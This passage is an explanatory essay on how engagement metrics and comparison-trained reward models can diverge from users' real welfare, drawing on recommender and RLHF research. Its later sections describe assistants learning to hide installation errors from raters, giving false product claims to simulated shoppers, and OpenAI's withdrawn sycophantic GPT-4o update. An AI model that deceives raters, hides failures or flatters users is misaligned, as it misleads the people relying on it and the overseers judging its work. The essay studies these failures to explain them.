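The score also reflects more deliberate reactions, such as marking a post "not interested", which is closer to a stated preference than to a click. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the weight on the prediction that a user will do this went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 by early December. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan welcomed an earlier version of this penalty because it lets people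 improve their feeds by teaching the software what they don't want.

Engineers make an assumption about values when they decide which actions to predict and how to weight them. They can check the predictions against what users do. If the model gives each of a thousand posts a 4% chance of a reply, about forty should get one. But they can't check this way whether replying was good for the user. The log may also contain only one click from a woman who then helps at a food bank every Saturday for five years.

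### An impulsive self and a reflective self

A company could care only about its users' happiness and still make them worse off by using engagement to measure it. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how this could happen with a model in which each user has an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as what the person really wants.

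A user looks at one item after another. Until her reflective self has had enough, each item is worth *v* to it on average. She gives up *W*, the value of whatever she would otherwise be doing, so her net gain is *v* − *W* per item. After each item, there is a chance *q* that her reflective self would still benefit from more. Otherwise, any further items are worth nothing to her, but she still gives up *W* for each one.

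She can leave at that point only if the item she has just seen doesn't appeal to her impulsive self. With probability *p* it does, and she goes on to the next item without deciding to.

On average she wants 1 + *q* + *q*² + … items, which adds up to 1/(1 − *q*). She then sees another *p* + *p*² + …, or *p*/(1 − *p*), that she doesn't want. Her average session and her utility are therefore:

items seen = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

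utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Her reflective self decides whether to open the app, and won't if it expects her utility to be negative. The table shows what happens as the items become harder to resist, with *q* = 0.9, *v* = 1.3 and *W* = 1.

| Chance *p* that impulse keeps her there | Items seen | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 12.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 0 |
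| 0.8 | None, because she stays away | 0 (using the app would give −1) |

If a company tried content that was harder and harder to resist, its sessions would get steadily longer until users suddenly left. Sessions are longest when *p* is 0.75, where the user gains nothing from using the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens if *p* is the only thing a company can change.

The company can't foresee this from records of how long people stay, because the formula for items seen gives the same result when the values of *p* and *q* are swapped. If each item is worth 5, *q* is 0.9 and *p* is 0.7, the average session is 12.3 items and the user's utility is 37.7. After a swap, her sessions have the same average length and vary in the same way, but her utility is only 4.3. This is a failure of identification, like the two shoppers with identical receipts, but here the company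 could learn more by asking users or by counting how many have stopped coming.

Content that is hard to resist may also be better. Suppose *v* starts at 1.3 and rises by 0.05 for every 0.1 increase in *p*. The user's utility then rises from 3 to about 4.5 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.55, and falls to zero at about 0.88. Engagement is therefore a good guide to utility only until *p* reaches about 0.55.

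Engagement can also mislead when impulse plays no part. Suppose a man wants to learn to make a drawer that runs smoothly. One course teaches him in two videos, each worth 3 to him, and another in ten, each worth 1.3. If the time he spends on each video is worth 1, he gains a net 4 from the short course and 3 from the long one. But the long course gets five times as much engagement, because it takes him longer to become competent.

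Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever engagement and utility favour different content, the more engaging content either is harder to resist, or holds people's interest for longer but is worth less per item. If nothing on a platform is very hard to resist and everything is about equally valuable, choosing what engages people most is close to choosing what is best for them.

There is some reason to expect real feeds to favour impulse. In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) argues that fast, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgments and more alike from one person to the next. This makes them easier to predict, so software trained to predict behaviour will learn most about them. Lerman proposes a mechanism but does not measure *p* on any platform.

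The model also counts only one side of people's inner conflicts. If someone enjoys an evening of silly videos but disapproves of it the next morning, it counts only the disapproval. That may be right for a man who keeps missing sleep, but it seems too strict for one who just thinks he ought to read more novels.

### Items that a few people love

Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, find a large loss even when users have no trouble controlling themselves. In their model, a system shows a user two items at a time, and she takes the one that is better for her, or neither. Popular items are worth about the same to everyone. Niche items are worth a great deal to a few people and slightly less than nothing to everyone else.

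For example, a popular item might be worth 1 to everybody, while a niche item is worth 999 to one user in a thousand and −1 to the rest, so its average value is zero. A click counts once whether the item was worth 1 or 999, so a system that maximises clicks gains little by finding the one user who would love the niche item. Besbes and colleagues prove that if such users are rare enough, the system gets the most engagement by never showing anyone a niche item.

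The paper compares this with a system that begins by showing one item of each kind. If the user ignores the niche item, the system goes back to popular ones. By the paper's formulas, this happens after a single visit for about nine in ten users who dislike niche items. If the user takes the niche item, the system keeps offering more. The size of the loss depends on how much the company cares about the future.

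| How much the company values each visit compared with the one before | Change in engagement | Change in users' utility |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first visit counts | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 90% | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 99% | −0.12% | +53.4% |

A patient company can therefore recover most of the lost utility with almost no loss to itself, without ever measuring utility. But the 53.4% is an average, and nearly all of it goes to the few people who love niche items. Everyone else loses slightly because they are first shown something they don't want. The exact figure also comes from an extreme assumption about tastes, though Besbes and colleagues got a similar pattern in simulations with less extreme tastes, as long as a strong liking for niche items was uncommon.

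This suggests a way to help people find a choir or a repair workshop that most users would scroll past. It works only if people recognise what is good for them when they see it, because the users in the model always choose their best option. When the retired teacher chose pottery over tutoring, the system would have recorded that she preferred pottery, even if tutoring would have been better for her.

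Besbes and colleagues include purchases among the signals that can mislead in this way. Unlike a click, a purchase shows that the buyer expected the item to be worth at least its price. But suppose two people each buy a £20 book of cello exercises. One practises from it for years, and the other never opens it. The shop records two identical sales, and its software will recommend similar books to both.

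### What Twitter users wanted to see

These models show what could go wrong, but not how often it does. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence from a real feed. The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

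The table shows how the tweets that Twitter's ranking chose differed from the latest tweets, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |

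Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, so the study doesn't show that engagement ranking gave people a worse feed than no ranking. But Twitter's own randomised tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. Someone who measured value by time spent would have missed that satisfaction with the tweets hardly rose, and that it fell for political tweets.

The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they rated every tweet instead of scrolling past most of them. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by what each person said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan. But it became less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the person's political opponents, so it isn't clear that following stated preferences is better for society.

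In a newer study, described in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), researchers asked 715 X users about 19 personal values and then looked for those values in two feeds, one of posts from accounts the users followed and one that X's software had selected. The accounts people chose to follow reflected their values, but 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* quotes the researchers as finding an "overall negative correlation" between those values and the content X was more likely to amplify.

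Following an account and replying to a post are both choices, so the study shows a conflict between two of a person's choices, as well as between what she says and what she does. She may follow a gardening club because she wants to hear from it, and reply to a politician because he annoyed her. A company that treats both as signs of what she wants will probably learn more from her replies, because people reply to posts more often than they follow new accounts.

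In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users who could choose which values to promote got feeds quite different from their engagement-ranked ones.

### Paying people to stay away

People who are satisfied with individual posts might still be better off spending less time on a platform. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues tested this just before the 2018 US midterm elections. They asked 2,743 Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was about $100. The researchers then paid a random group of those who would accept $102 or less to deactivate.

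People who stopped using Facebook for the experiment gained about an hour a day, and their wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations compared with people who kept using it. About 80% said the break had been good for them. They also knew less about the news. After the experiment, they used Facebook roughly a quarter less than the comparison group and wanted less money to give it up again.

Before the break, these people's choices implied that Facebook was worth a lot to them, but going without it made them slightly happier. They may have misjudged how much they would miss it. Some may also value Facebook for reasons that a mood survey wouldn't detect, such as keeping in touch with a distant cousin or knowing what is going on in the world. A much larger 2025 study by Allcott and many colleagues also found small gains. Staying off Facebook for six weeks improved people's emotional state by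 0.06 standard deviations, and staying off Instagram improved it by 0.04. Neither study supports the view that social media use is worthless or mostly harmful for the average user.

Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, tested for impulsive phone use more directly. They gave some of about 2,000 Android users an app for setting limits on their own future screen time. The limits were optional, and someone in full control of her phone use would have no reason to set one. People with the app cut their use of social media and similar apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. The researchers also paid other users to cut down for a few weeks, and they kept using their phones less after the payments stopped, which suggests that much of their earlier use was habit.

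Using a model of habit and self-control, Allcott and colleagues estimate that lack of self-control causes 31% of social media use. That figure depends on the model, but the 22 minutes come from what people chose to do when they were given a way to limit their use. Without that option, a log of screen time would have shown only that they wanted to use their phones.

### When nobody wants to leave alone

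Even someone with perfect self-control might stay on a platform she would like to see disappear. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked about 1,000 American college students how much they would have to be paid to leave TikTok for four weeks. Some of the offers were real, so students had a reason to answer truthfully.

The average TikTok user wanted $59 to leave the platform if everyone else stayed, but would pay $28 to have all the participating students at their university leave, themselves included. Instagram users would pay $10 on average for the same arrangement. Bursztyn and colleagues estimate that 64% of active TikTok users would be better off if the platform didn't exist.

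These answers are consistent. The average student would rather stay with everyone else than leave alone, but would most like everyone to leave. She can choose only between the first two. She watches TikTok every evening because her friends do, and her watch time looks the same as it would if she were glad that TikTok existed. As with the two estate agents and their cars, adding up individual choices gives the wrong answer about what the group wants.

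Part of the $59 probably reflects a fear of being left out of conversations, which is closer to belonging than to recognition. The students also had to predict how they would feel on a campus without TikTok, which few of them had experienced. They may have imagined it as more sociable than it would be.

### What wasted time can tell us about the three goods

These experiments show that time spent on a platform can rise while satisfaction stays flat or falls, and that many people would spend less time there if they could. None of them measured contribution, recognition or competence, so we need a further argument to conclude that people are losing these goods.

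One such argument concerns *W*, the value of what a user would otherwise be doing. A platform has no record of the evening she might have spent tutoring or playing the cello. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that she can judge fairly well whether a visit will be worth it, but people often underestimate how much they help others, or mistake the difficulty of practice for a lack of progress.

Suppose *p* is 0.5 and the other numbers are as in the earlier table. If the user thinks her time is worth 1 per item, she expects to gain 2 from opening the app. If her time is really worth 1.2, because tutoring would do more for her than she realises, she loses 0.2, even though she opens the app willingly and may never regret it.

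This argument seems plausible, but it depends on what people would do instead, which wouldn't necessarily be useful work. In the 2018 experiment, people who left Facebook spent more time with family and friends, but also watched more television alone.

Clicks, watch time and purchases also miss what happens after people leave the screen. A repair video and a prank video may get the same watch time, even though the repair video taught a viewer to fix her neighbour's bicycle. The platform could find this out by asking her a month later, but not from its log of what she watched.

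### What people gain from an audience

Platforms also provide these goods, especially to people who make things for others. The strongest evidence on contribution comes from October 2005, when the government blocked Chinese Wikipedia in mainland China. Editors in places such as Taiwan and Hong Kong could still use the site, but they had lost most of their potential readers and fellow editors. Xiaoquan Zhang and Feng Zhu (2011), in *Group Size and Incentives to Contribute*, found that these editors cut their contributions by 42.8% on average. Those who had talked more with other editors cut theirs by more.

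If the editors had written only for the pleasure of writing, losing readers wouldn't have mattered much to them. If they had written only because the encyclopedia needed the work, they might have done more to make up for the missing editors. They seem to have cared about being useful to many people, being part of a group, or both. We can see this in their behaviour because the block changed the size of their audience without their choosing it. While the audience was stable, their edits alone wouldn't have shown how much it mattered to them.

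Björn Lindström and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analysed more than a million posts by over 4,000 people and found that they posted more quickly when their posts had been getting more likes. Together with Gallus's awards, this suggests that platforms give many people a kind of appreciation they want. But animals also press levers faster when they get more food, and a habit of posting for likes needn't mean that the likes improve anyone's life.

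A feed's ranking score leaves out most of this because it predicts what the reader will do, not what that will mean to the author. X's formula gives a post points when the reader is likely to reply, whether with thanks or an insult. According to Mick, X has begun labelling posts that fish for replies, and X says that predicted replies will not count towards the ranking of posts with this label. This resembles the way people who openly seek esteem tend to lose it, except that here software imposes the penalty.

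Popularity is also an unreliable sign of skill. Lerman describes the MusicLab experiment, in which people rated and downloaded songs by unknown artists. When the site ranked songs by earlier downloads, a few songs got most of the attention, and the songs that did well varied greatly between identical versions of the site. A song's quality, as judged by listeners who hadn't seen the rankings, poorly predicted its popularity.

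*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that X's software can lift one post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place in a reader's feed, if fewer than 1,000 people have seen it. By December the follower limit was 50,000, according to Mick, and early likes helped decide which new post got the place. This gives new authors a chance to find an audience, but the software doesn't favour those to whom an audience would matter most.

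## What can a reward model trained on comparisons not learn?

A company that builds an AI assistant can show raters two answers to a request and ask which is better, instead of guessing what people want from their clicks and replies. But the raters' choices only show how they think the two answers compare. These choices can't show whether the person was better off for having made the request, and they are a poor guide to anything raters overlook, can't see or disagree about.

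### The Bradley–Terry formula

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If *x* is a request, or "prompt", and A and B are two answers to it, the chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(*x*, A) − *r*(*x*, B))

*r*(*x*, A) is the reward model's score for answer A. The logistic function, σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*t*), converts the difference between the two answers' scores into the probability that A is preferred. That probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A scores one point higher, and 88% if A scores two points higher.

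Developers find the scores by adjusting the model to reduce its "loss", which measures how badly it predicts the raters' choices. For one comparison,

loss = −ln σ(*r*(*x*, chosen answer) − *r*(*x*, rejected answer))

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. With enough comparisons, the average loss is lowest when the predicted percentages match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

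OpenAI used this loss for InstructGPT, an early assistant. Its contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and every pair of answers in a ranking counted as a comparison (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train an assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model. This method relies on the same formula, so it has the same limits.

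### The value of having asked

Suppose a man asks an assistant to write a speech for his daughter's wedding. One draft scores 3 and another scores 2, so the formula predicts that 73% of raters will prefer the first. It would predict the same if the drafts scored −7 and −8. We can add any quantity *c*(*x*) that depends only on the prompt, and it cancels:

[*r*(*x*, A) + *c*(*x*)] − [*r*(*x*, B) + *c*(*x*)] = *r*(*x*, A) − *r*(*x*, B)

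The man may be better off for having asked, because he was too nervous to write anything himself, or worse off, because his daughter would have treasured a clumsy speech in his own words. Either way, the effect is the same for both drafts, so it is part of *c*(*x*), and comparing the drafts can't reveal it. For the same reason, receipts don't show what a clean river is worth to a shopper.

Because the loss ignores such shifts, the InstructGPT researchers added the same constant to every score so that answers written by their contractors scored zero on average. This fixes the overall level of the scores, but *c*(*x*) can still differ from prompt to prompt.

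A reward model still has to score every answer, and its scores may turn out to be roughly comparable between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested this in *Poolwise* by using six reward models to pick the best 30% of answers from a pool covering 378 prompts. They then removed differences between prompts by subtracting from each answer's score the average score of other answers to the same prompt, and picked again. People had rated the second selection less helpful than the first, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

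The original scores therefore contained some information about which prompts had good answers, even in the three models trained only on comparisons. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski could add more of this information by training small reward models on the average rating for each prompt. But these ratings measure how helpful an answer is, and we couldn't use even a perfect measure of the quality of wedding speeches to determine whether the man should have written his own.

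### When differences are enough

Developers can reply that an assistant doesn't need to know *c*(*x*). Once it has a prompt, it only has to choose among answers, and the differences between their scores are enough for that.

Rafailov and colleagues prove this for the usual kind of training, which rewards high scores but penalises the assistant for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The best it can do is to give each answer *y* with a probability proportional to

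(earlier probability of *y*) × *e*^(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*)

where a larger *β* keeps it closer to its earlier behaviour. Adding *c*(*x*) multiplies this expression by the same factor for every answer, so the probabilities don't change.

The reply is right if each prompt is a separate problem. InstructGPT's training worked this way: the assistant received a random prompt, answered it and got a score, and the exercise ended there. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that many methods treat prompts as independent. In real use, though, an assistant's answers affect what people ask later.

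A widower might talk to an assistant in the evenings. It could chat warmly or suggest that he ring his sister. Raters slightly prefer the warm chat, which also brings him back more often.

| | Warm chat | Suggesting he ring his sister |
|---|---|---|
| Score for each conversation | 2 | 1 |
| Conversations a week | 10 | 4 |
| Weekly total if *c*(*x*) = 0 | 20 | 4 |
| Weekly total if *c*(*x*) = −3 | −10 | −8 |

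In the last row, he loses 3 with each conversation because he would otherwise have spent the time with somebody who knows him. The suggestion is then better for him over the week, although raters would compare the two replies exactly as before. Developers need to know *c*(*x*) to choose between the replies.

Some developers look beyond a single reply. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes an assistant trained with a model that predicts what real users will do later in a conversation and after it ends. In a live test, more users kept coming back. The method accounts for how one reply affects the next, but return visits are a poor substitute for *c*(*x*), and in the widower's case they would count in favour of the warm chat.

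The developers' reply also fails when not helping is an option that raters are never offered. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose letting raters reject every answer. To score an answer, they divide the share of raters who choose it by the share who reject every answer, then take the natural logarithm. If 60% choose the first wedding speech, 10% choose the second and 30% reject both, the first scores ln(60/30), or 0.69, and the second scores ln(10/30), or −1.10. A score above zero means raters found the speech acceptable. Ordinary comparisons would show only the gap between the two scores, 1.79.

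Rho and Lee used these scores to build software that gives no answer unless it finds an acceptable one. It gave unacceptable answers 70% less often than software that always gave the best of several attempts. But a rater who accepts a speech judges only that it is good enough. To measure the value of asking for it, developers would need raters to compare it with the speech the man would have written himself, which the raters have never seen.

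### A solution or a hint

Comparisons can also mislead us about things that do differ between two answers. Suppose a student asks for help with a maths problem. A full solution is worth 2 to her now, because she can hand in her homework, but it lowers her later skill by 1.5, because she doesn't learn the method. A hint is worth only 1 now, but another 1 later. In total, the solution is worth 0.5 and the hint 2.

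A rater who gives later skill a weight of *w* values the solution at 2 − 1.5*w* and the hint at 1 + *w*. The formula then gives the chance that the rater prefers the solution.

| Weight on later skill | Value of solution | Value of hint | Chance of preferring the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 1.85 | 1.1 | 68% |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 18% |

If raters give later skill a weight of 0.1, the reward model will learn that the solution is 0.75 points better. More comparisons would only make this estimate more precise.

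Training can then turn a mild preference among raters into a strong tendency in the assistant. Suppose the assistant gave solutions and hints equally often before training, and *β* is 0.25. By Rafailov and colleagues' formula, it will now give solutions *e*^(0.75/0.25), or about 20, times as often as hints. Only about one student in 21 will get a hint, even though about a third of raters would have chosen it.

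The weight of 0.1 is invented, and raters who are teachers might give later skill much more weight. But there are reasons to expect the weight to be low. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, points out that raters work under time pressure and may prefer an answer because it is longer or sounds more confident. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that on-the-spot judgments can mislead when an answer's consequences come later. A rater who has never met the student also can't find out whether she learned the method.

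### Answers that nobody compared

If raters only see full solutions, the reward model gets no direct evidence about hints. It will still score hints, based on patterns in those comparisons. If raters preferred longer and more complete solutions, a two-line hint would probably score badly, even though no rater had ever rejected one.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies a related problem, in which software misidentifies the options a person was choosing between. In the paper's example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy design catches her eye, and she doesn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts. Software that assumes she considered both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

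They tested such mistakes with a simulated person and robot on small maps, where some squares contained lava. In one test, the person considered only routes that ended at a goal, so she took a long route through lava. The robot assumed she had also considered a route that avoided the lava and had rejected it, so it inferred the wrong preferences. The worst errors came when the person had only bad routes to choose from and the robot assumed she had better ones. Her choice could then look like the worst available, and the robot would infer the opposite of what she wanted.

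The mistakes weren't always harmful. Freedman and colleagues prove that the mistakes cancel out on average under certain conditions, and they suggest that robots should generally err towards assuming that people had many options. Their tests also used demonstrations rather than comparisons. Developers who ask raters to compare two answers know exactly which two answers the raters were choosing between.

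The mistake is easier to make with records of ordinary use. If a student accepts a full solution and moves on, developers may wrongly assume she chose it over everything else the assistant could have said, including a hint it never offered her.

### Outcomes that raters can't see

An assistant may also do part of its work where raters can't see it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from raters, who see only a log.

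Suppose a failed installation is worth −2 to the user, and not attempting it is worth 0. Raters who see an error message in the log know that the installation failed. If the log is blank, they think there is a 90% chance that the assistant didn't try and a 10% chance that it failed and hid the error, so they value the result at −0.2. By the Bradley–Terry formula, 86% of them will prefer the blank log, even if the installation failed both times. Training on these comparisons will teach the assistant to hide errors.

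Lang and colleagues prove a general version of this result, assuming that what happens fully determines what raters see. If the behaviour that looks best to raters isn't actually the best, it must have at least one of two faults. It may make raters overestimate the results more than the best behaviour would, which they call "deceptive inflation". Or it may give up some real value to stop raters from underestimating the results, which they call "overjustification". They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

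Developers might try to correct for what raters can't see. In a test with four cases, Lang and colleagues found that this correction led to the best behaviour in three, whereas ordinary training had failed in all four. But it doesn't always work, even if developers know exactly what raters believe, because when raters can't tell two outcomes apart, their choices depend only on the average value they expect.

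For example, a rater may read an assistant's help with an essay and think the student is as likely to learn from it as not. The rater will make the same choices whether learning is worth 1 and not learning −1, or 10 and −10, because the expected value is zero in both cases. As with clicks, much of what matters for competence and contribution happens later, where raters can't see it.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, extend this work to answers that affect raters' expectations. They trained small assistants to advise shoppers played by a larger language model. The shoppers couldn't see all the products' features, and gave their ratings straight after the conversation. As training went on, the ratings rose, but the shoppers' purchases became so bad that buying nothing would have been better on average. One assistant claimed that two products had the screen resolution a shopper needed,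 when neither did.

Liang and colleagues then asked the simulated shoppers for ratings only after showing them what they would end up with. Assistants trained on these later ratings gave more truthful advice, and both the ratings and the purchases improved. This suggests comparisons can work better when raters know the outcome. But whether a student will understand algebra next year is much harder to simulate than whether a television has the right screen.

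### Averaging over people who disagree

Developers usually combine comparisons from many raters without telling the reward model who made each one. Raters often disagree. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects raters' choices but is not given to the reward model, such as who the raters are or what instructions they received.

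If raters compare every pair of answers equally often, a reward model trained on their choices provably ranks answers by their Borda count, a score taken from a voting system. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating another answer. This score depends on how many people prefer an answer, but not directly on how much better the answer is for them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from well-off families and don't want to read about Pell Grants, which help students with low incomes. Suppose including this information makes an answer 1 point worse for 80% of users, because it wastes their time, and 20 points better for the other 20%. On average the answer improves by 3.2 points, but four out of five users would prefer it without the information, so the reward model will give the answer that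 includes it a lower score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model will still correctly rank answers by their average value when people disagree, provided that their disagreements amount to the same kind of random variation around every answer. But they also prove that no method can always recover this ranking from combined comparisons. They note that giving more weight to strong preferences is risky too, because the people with the most extreme preferences would then have the most influence.

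Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, with a wide range indicating disagreement. They tried it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of prompts designed to trick an assistant. Using the bottom of each answer's predicted range as its score reduced this to 13%, and was nearly as accurate on helpfulness.

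Another solution is to keep people's comparisons separate. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) fits a Bradley–Terry model for each user, so a student who needs a grant no longer gets the majority's scores. This requires enough comparisons from each user. If developers don't know who made which comparison and try to find groups of similar raters in the combined data, it becomes harder to establish whether the data determine the scores, according to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026).

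Training a separate model for each user also doesn't settle how to add up their scores. The formula bases the gap between two options' scores on how consistently a person chooses between them. If two students would gain equally from a hint but one chooses carelessly, her scores will be closer together and she will seem to care less.

### Separating values from mistakes

Before developers can correct for raters' mistakes, they have to know which choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that developers can't work this out from behaviour alone. They model a person as a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a "planner", which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases. Even if we knew what she would do in every situation, any reward function would fit her behaviour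 when combined with a suitable planner.

A rater who always picks the full solution may think solutions are better and choose well, think hints are better and always choose badly, or not care and pick solutions out of habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we can't solve this problem by choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists often do. Putting a minus sign in front of both her wants and her planner turns "she wants solutions and picks what she wants" into "she wants the opposite and picks what she doesn't want", so the second explanation is hardly more complicated than the first. A realistic account of her biases would be more complicated than either. They can't prove this last point, because nobody has exactly defined a realistic account, but they point out that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding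 one.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that we need "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they make mistakes, which we can't get from observation. People often agree about when somebody is acting against her own interests, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

The Bradley–Terry formula makes an assumption of this kind, that raters lean towards the better answer and make only random mistakes. This rules out raters who always choose badly, which seems reasonable, but it also rules out raters who consistently give too little weight to later skill.

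If 68% of raters prefer the solution, the formula implies that it is 0.75 points better than the hint. That would be correct for a man who needs the answer by tonight and will hardly ever do such a problem again. The solution might be worth 2 points to him now and nothing later, and the hint 1 point now and 0.25 later. The same estimate is wrong for the student, for whom the hint is 1.5 points better. Raters who judge his case correctly and raters who misjudge hers would produce the same comparisons.

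Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, applies this argument to comparisons made with limited attention. In Xing's model,

ln(odds of choosing A) = default + attention × (true value of A − true value of B)

where the default is a tendency to choose A for other reasons, such as its format or its place on the screen. If raters split evenly, the answers may be equally good, or one may be much better in a way that raters don't notice. The formula treats the two cases alike. Xing proves that without further assumptions, comparisons can't separate true value, attention and defaults. Even when we know there are no defaults, halving the raters' attention means that we need about four times as many comparisons to find out which answer is better.

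If raters' attention is uneven, a reward model can rank answers in the wrong order even when most raters pick the better answer in each comparison. In an example based on Xing's, answer A is better than B, and B is better than C. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time because C's faults are obvious next to B. On average, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 64%. The reward model therefore ranks B first, as Siththaranjan and colleagues' result about Borda counts would predict.

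Xing looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different AI models. The votes contained circular patterns, like A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, too strong to be due to chance. No set of single scores can reproduce such patterns. Uneven attention would explain them, but so would disagreement between voters, because a group's votes can be circular even if each member has a consistent ranking.

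### What else developers use to train assistants

Developers now combine human comparisons with other signals. They write principles for how an assistant should behave, use AI models to judge its answers, and train it on tasks whose results software can check, such as maths problems with known answers or programs that must pass tests. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, preference data may also include ratings, critiques and notes on whether an answer followed particular rules.

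Written principles can make up for some of what raters neglect. Lang and colleagues mention that such principles, in a company's constitution or model specification, may guide raters' choices. If raters followed a principle to consider what a student will be able to do later, and this raised the weight they gave to her skill from 0.1 to 0.5, the share who preferred the solution would fall from 68% to 44%. But somebody must first think of the good, write it down, and decide when it matters more than finishing the homework.

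An AI model can apply such principles to far more answers than human raters could. But *c*(*x*) still cancels if the model only compares answers to the same prompt. An AI judge also has no information about what happens to the student afterwards unless somebody provides it. Liang and colleagues note that replacing human feedback with AI feedback has produced similar results.

Checkable tasks avoid some of these problems, because a program either passes its tests or doesn't, whatever raters think of it. But the tests check only the answer, not how it affects the person who asked for it. A full solution to the student's maths problem would pass, and a hint would fail because it doesn't contain the answer. The hint would do better if developers checked whether she could solve a similar problem by herself a week later, but they would need data about students, which a list of problems with known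 answers doesn't contain.

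## What happens to these goods when users' approval guides AI assistants?

Developers can also learn from the people who use an assistant. ChatGPT and Claude both let users give answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a company can train on this feedback. A student who asks for help knows her own situation better than any rater does, and she could come back a week later to say whether she had learned the method. But if she gives feedback at all, she will probably do so as soon as she has read the answer.

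Several randomised experiments have found a gap between what users approve of and what benefits them. There is much less evidence that training on approval has made assistants worse, and the clearest example is a single update to ChatGPT.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or prone to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also fuelled users' anger and urged them to act on impulse.

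OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose a man with no savings asks whether he should leave his job to open a café. The main signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering answer 2 points ahead. If the main signal has 90% of the weight and users' ratings have the rest, the candid answer wins by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If the main signal's share falls to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. These numbers are invented, but they show how a change in the weights can reverse an assistant's behaviour even when the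 scores for both answers stay the same.

Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it. The results were good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later described this as "the wrong call". The company had used approval both to train the model and to test it, and a test of whether users like a model can't detect that it has become too good at pleasing them.

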